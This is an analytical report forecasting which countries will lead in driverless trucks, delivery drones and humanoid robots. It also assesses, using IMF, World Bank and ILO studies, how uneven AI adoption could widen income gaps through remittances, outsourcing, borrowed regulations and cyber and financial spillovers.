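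Mines are easier for autonomous trucks because the company controls the site. GlobalData counted 3,832 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, 2,108 of them in China (iChongqing's *From Test Grounds to Worksites, China Scales Up Real-world Deployment* (2026)). Europe is at an earlier stage. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025) describes tests on German public roads and approval for driverless work in freight yards in Estonia.

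At the end of 2030, the United States will probably have the largest number of heavy trucks running on public highways with nobody on board (70 percent), and China will probably have more than Europe (75 percent). The second forecast differs from the World Economic Forum's, which expects driverless trucks to make up 29 percent of 2035 truck sales for medium-distance routes between depots in the United States, 26 percent in Europe and 19 percent in China. The Forum places China last because driverless trucks save less money there and cost more upfront than ordinary ones, but it adds that government support could close the gap. China is still more likely to be ahead of Europe in 2030 because it already has trucks and convoys in commercial use, while Europe has to agree on rules across borders.

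China would overtake the United States if its regulators let convoys run on major highways without a driver in the lead vehicle. It could also lead on a broader count that includes city delivery vehicles, since Pony.ai aims to have 100,000 light trucks by 2030. The company still needs approval to run them without drivers.

Delays in the United States would also weaken the forecast. California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to repeal the rules (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). McKinsey's experts now predict that fully driverless trucking will become viable in 2032, a year later than they expected in 2023, and have raised their estimates of its development cost by 50 to 60 percent. If Aurora still had only a few hundred trucks at the end of 2028,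 McKinsey's date would look more plausible than Goldman Sachs'.

### Delivery drones

The United States will probably make the most drone deliveries in 2028 (70 percent), with China the main rival. American companies already have large retail customers and approval to fly beyond the operator's line of sight, so the forecast does not depend on the FAA finishing its general rule. It would be wrong if Chinese cities outside Shenzhen took up food delivery by drone as quickly as Texas has, or if the FAA withdrew approvals after a collision with a crewed aircraft.

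The next country with a nationwide drone delivery network will probably be a low- or middle-income one (70 percent). A small country with one national health service can cover most of its territory from a few bases, as Rwanda did. American money for Zipline makes an African country the most likely candidate, but governments there would still have to pay for the flights. If several of those governments signed agreements and then let them lapse, a small rich country buying drones for its hospitals or postal service would become more likely.

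### Humanoid robots

Chinese customers bought 77.9 percent of the nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the market researcher IDC's figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Other counts vary widely, but all of them put China far ahead. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000 for the same half-year, the last for Chinese makers alone. A Chinese industry report covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives more than 40,000.

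Most of these robots are not yet deployed for real work. About 69 percent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier (Koetsier 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). At least 60 percent of the robots sold in China went to these uses, even if every robot sold elsewhere did too. The remaining 31 percent of world shipments amounts to fewer than 8,000 robots.

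Price is no longer the main obstacle for humanoid robots. The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Spread over five years at 10 percent interest, that is about $7,900 a year before maintenance and supervision, far less than a South Korean factory worker costs. It is still unclear how much useful work a humanoid can do in that time.

China will probably have the most humanoid robots doing paid work at the end of 2030 (an 80 percent chance), because Chinese companies make 95 percent of them and can refine them with customers nearby. The United States is the most likely to come second (55 percent), ahead of South Korea, Japan and Germany. South Korea has perhaps a one in three chance of having the most humanoids per factory worker, since it already has the most industrial robots per factory worker and has large car and electronics industries.

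IDC expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to exceed 750,000 in 2030. If most robots were still going to laboratories and exhibitions in 2028, China's lead in shipments would be poor evidence that it leads in putting them to work. The forecast of a Chinese lead would be wrong if American or South Korean factories had more humanoids on regular shifts than Chinese factories did. To check that, researchers would need to count the robots that companies build for their own factories, which shipment figures may miss.

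## What follows if some countries get advanced AI years before others?

Countries that use AI heavily will probably pull further ahead in income, though current estimates put the extra gap at only a few percent over ten years. The gap depends more on how much a country uses AI than on when it gets it. Countries that hardly use AI can still lose income when employers and clients abroad adopt it, and AI-assisted cyberattacks can reach any country with computers. But late adopters can benefit by learning from other countries' accidents and copying their rules.

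### The IMF's estimate of the income gap

The most detailed estimate comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each region of the world, meaning its output from the same labour and capital. They use the region's exposure (here the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect), its preparedness (an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and its access to chips and other technology:

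gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

The benchmark comes from earlier estimates for Britain, and access is 1 unless something restricts it. The same formula can compare two regions. In work that countries mostly don't trade, such as health care and construction, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35, respectively. The gain in low-income countries is therefore about 32 percent of the American gain ((0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67)). With equal preparedness, it would be 70 percent.

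Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy, in which firms respond by investing and trading more. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies, such as Japan, Britain and Canada | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
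| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Economists disagree widely about the size of the gains. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7 percent in ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is 6.8 percent. The model assumes 1.5 percent in the low case and 4.3 percent in the high one. Georgieva, the IMF's head, has since suggested in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth. That would be about 5 percent over a decade, compared with nearly 4 percent in the model's high case.

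In the high case, the ratio of American GDP to that of low-income countries would rise by about 2.6 percent in ten years (1.054 / 1.027). If Americans were 50 times as rich at the start, they would be about 51 times as rich at the end. A poor country could offset that by growing a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for some other reason. But small differences add up if they last. The World Bank estimates that British income per person was about four times India's at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times by the end of the twentieth century. On average, that gap widened by only about 4 percent per decade.

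The model can't test whether well-prepared countries gain more from AI, because its formula assumes they do. It also leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries. Its measure of exposure counts workers' tasks, so it may understate the gains from robots. That matters most for China, which ranks in the middle of the table but has the most humanoid robots and may soon have the most robotaxis.

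Cerutti and colleagues tried two other scenarios. In the first, restrictions on chips and other technology halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The American GDP gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, instead of twice. In the second, poorer countries become as prepared for AI as the best-prepared in their group, but much of the gap remains because low-income countries would still score only 0.48 for preparedness.

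### Getting AI late or using it less

Suppose the American gain of 5.4 percent builds up evenly over ten years and then stops. A country that follows the same path two years late would have gained about 4.3 percent by year ten and would catch up by year twelve. A country that starts on time but gains half as much would have gained 2.7 percent by year ten and would stay behind. A delay would have to last five years to leave a country that far behind in year ten.

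AI assistants reached most countries almost at once, so their effect on income gaps between countries will depend mainly on how much each country uses them. Earlier technologies support this, since poor countries got each new one with less delay but kept using them less than rich countries did.

Delay would matter much more if AI made growth very fast. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that if AI automates AI research, growth might stay bounded or become explosive, depending on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If AI made a leading economy grow by 10 percent a year, a two-year lead would put it 21 percent ahead. A company that kept its strongest models internal for two years could give its home country a large advantage, even if everyone else had good AI assistants.

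Anthropic warns that heavy AI use in rich countries could reverse poorer countries' recent tendency to catch up and make living standards diverge, as they did in the age of electricity and the combustion engine. The warning depends on whether countries that use AI more also gain more productivity from it, which country-level usage figures can't show.

### The case for catching up

Falling prices are the simplest reason to expect poorer countries to catch up. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent, but that regulatory uncertainty, slow-moving organisations and lack of trust still hold back adoption. Experts at an IMF workshop in December 2025 worked through two five-year scenarios, one with uneven adoption and one with very fast adoption. Advanced economies were better placed to gain in both.

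The World Bank is more optimistic about poorer countries because they have fewer office jobs to lose. According to its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make 16.2 percent of jobs more productive in the first group and 18.7 percent in the second. The foreword to the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives higher shares of jobs at risk, under a tenth and over a third, but a similar ratio.

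The Bank argues that poorer countries can gain from small, cheap AI tools without building large models or data centres. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils using it gained nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical images let clinics screen 40 percent more patients a day for eye disease caused by diabetes. One in five small firms surveyed in six developing economies uses a chatbot, modestly below the American share.

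These are selected successes, and few researchers have checked results elsewhere. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The tools also need electricity and internet access, but nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access.

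The two institutions' findings are compatible, because AI can make a poor country richer while it falls further behind a rich one. Low-income countries gain in every version of the IMF's model, but Georgieva warned in October 2026 that the AI boom could leave some nations behind (The Jakarta Post, *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns*, 2026).

Within poorer countries, the gains may go to very few people. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses Claude data to measure how concentrated the value of AI use is across occupations. The index is close to 1 in developing economies, meaning a small group of professionals produces nearly all the value. It averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries and is falling in many of them. But Claude's users include many programmers, and the data leave out services such as Rori, so the index probably overstates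 the concentration.

### Disruption without the benefits

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is less reassuring about the jobs that poorer countries do have. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) covers 135 countries with two thirds of the world's workers. It separates occupations where AI could take over most tasks, such as clerical work, from those where it could help with some tasks and leave the rest to people. It then uses household surveys to identify which workers were online.

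Workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, even in poor countries, but many of the workers AI could help don't. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could improve belong to people without internet access. Almost all shop assistants in Poland are online, but only 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau are. In Mali, AI could affect 12 percent of jobs, but only a tenth of the workers in those jobs have internet access. A poor country could therefore lose clerical jobs to AI before its shopkeepers and drivers benefit from it.

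Fewer than 3 percent of workers in low-income countries have highly automatable jobs, so total job losses there would be small. But these are some of the best jobs available, and similar office work helped women enter the workforce in today's rich countries. If AI does this work from the start, poorer countries may never create many of these jobs.

The internet data are a weak point in the argument. Many of the surveys asked about internet access at home rather than at work, and for 18 countries Gmyrek and colleagues predicted access with a statistical model. An office can automate its filing even if its clerk has no internet at home. They also found that workers in poorer countries do less analysis than people with the same job title in richer ones. The usual exposure scores therefore overstate how much AI could change jobs in poorer countries.

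### Job losses that start abroad

A country can lose income to AI without using any, because some of its people's income comes from jobs or clients in other countries. Some of this income arrives as remittances, the money that migrants send home. Murugan and colleagues combined remittance data with their exposure scores, which measure how much of each country's work AI could speed up.

In Tajikistan, remittances equaled 47.9 percent of GDP in 2024. About 79 percent of remittances came from Russia in 2021, the latest year with data on their origin. Tajikistan's own exposure is low, at 0.222, while Russia's is 0.298. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's exposure to 0.300. It also raises exposure in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP.

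The figure of 0.300 seems too high for the whole economy. It is close to the average exposure of the countries sending remittances, so it appears to cover only the remittances. For every 100 that Tajiks produce at home, they receive 47.9 from abroad. Weighting the two sources by size gives (100 × 0.222 + 47.9 × 0.300) / 147.9, or about 0.25, which is near the middle of the countries measured.

A country's average exposure to AI is also a poor guide to how AI will affect its migrants' jobs. Many Tajiks in Russia work in construction and other manual jobs, which AI assistants hardly affect. Robots and driverless vehicles are a bigger threat to them, as they are to the guest workers who drive Dubai's taxis. If robotaxis replaced those drivers, families in South Asia would lose some of their income.

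Even a moderate loss of remittances could outweigh the local benefits of AI. A 10 percent fall in remittances from Russia would cost Tajik households the equivalent of 3.8 percent of GDP, more than low-income countries gain in ten years in the IMF model's high case.

Outsourcing creates a similar link. Murugan and colleagues cite a study in which staff at a large call centre resolved 15 percent more problems per hour after getting a generative AI tool. If the number of calls stayed the same, the centre would need 13 percent fewer people. A client in the United States could also replace the centre with an AI agent, even if nobody in India or the Philippines used one.

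Murugan and colleagues use call centres only as an illustration and do not estimate job losses. The whole outsourcing industry employs roughly 1 percent of workers in India and 4 percent in the Philippines, although Murugan and colleagues describe the share working in call centres as large. The industry matters more for exports and graduates' first jobs than for total employment. Georgieva reports that demand for workers in the Asia-Pacific region has fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for people who can use AI has grown. She sees no apparent effect on overall employment so far.

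These losses depend on when the richer country deploys AI. A country that deploys it much later isn't protected from the losses, and it bears them for longer without the gains. Outsourcing companies that adopt AI early could keep some clients by offering them cheaper service.

### First accidents and borrowed rules

The first places to deploy a machine in public also have the first accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They published their findings, so other cities and companies could learn from them.

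The investigation took 20 months, so a country that launches a few months after the leader learns little, while one that waits several years can see which problems recur. Small countries benefit most from waiting because they could never collect enough driving data of their own to prove that a car is safe.

Countries can also copy rules, as Tanzania did with Rwanda's rules for drones. In 2020, countries in a United Nations forum agreed on a regulation for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and Germany used it in 2021 to approve Mercedes-Benz's system. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so they don't have to repeat the tests. The regulation first limited the systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment later raised this to 130, so countries that waited got a more useful rule.

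A country that copies another's AI rules still needs people to enforce them. The World Bank found that regulators in low-income countries were much more likely than those in rich ones to say their budgets were too small. Developing countries also have few seats in the international bodies outside the UN that discuss AI rules, so they may adopt standards they had little part in writing.

Late adopters also buy systems that companies designed for other places. The World Bank gives the example of a medical AI, developed with data from rich countries, that suggested too many laboratory tests for conditions in Nigeria. Waiting doesn't solve this problem if the developer never collects local data. The World Bank advises governments to buy from suppliers in several countries and to be able to replace any one of them without rebuilding everything. Switching suppliers is easier for software than for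 a robotaxi fleet with its own depots and maps.

### Harms that ignore the order

Some harms from AI depend on who can misuse it or has invested in it, wherever those people live. Japan's modest use of AI assistants did not protect it from a rise in breaches through unauthorised access. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of such breaches in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the count doesn't separate those out.

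Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A country with few AI users and poorly protected hospitals or banks could therefore suffer more than a country that uses AI heavily but has good defences.

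Financial losses could spread in a similar way. Georgieva notes that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by the largest cloud companies rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. Investors around the world hold AI-related shares and debt, so pension savers in a country with no robotaxis and few AI agents could lose money if American AI companies fell short of investors' expectations.
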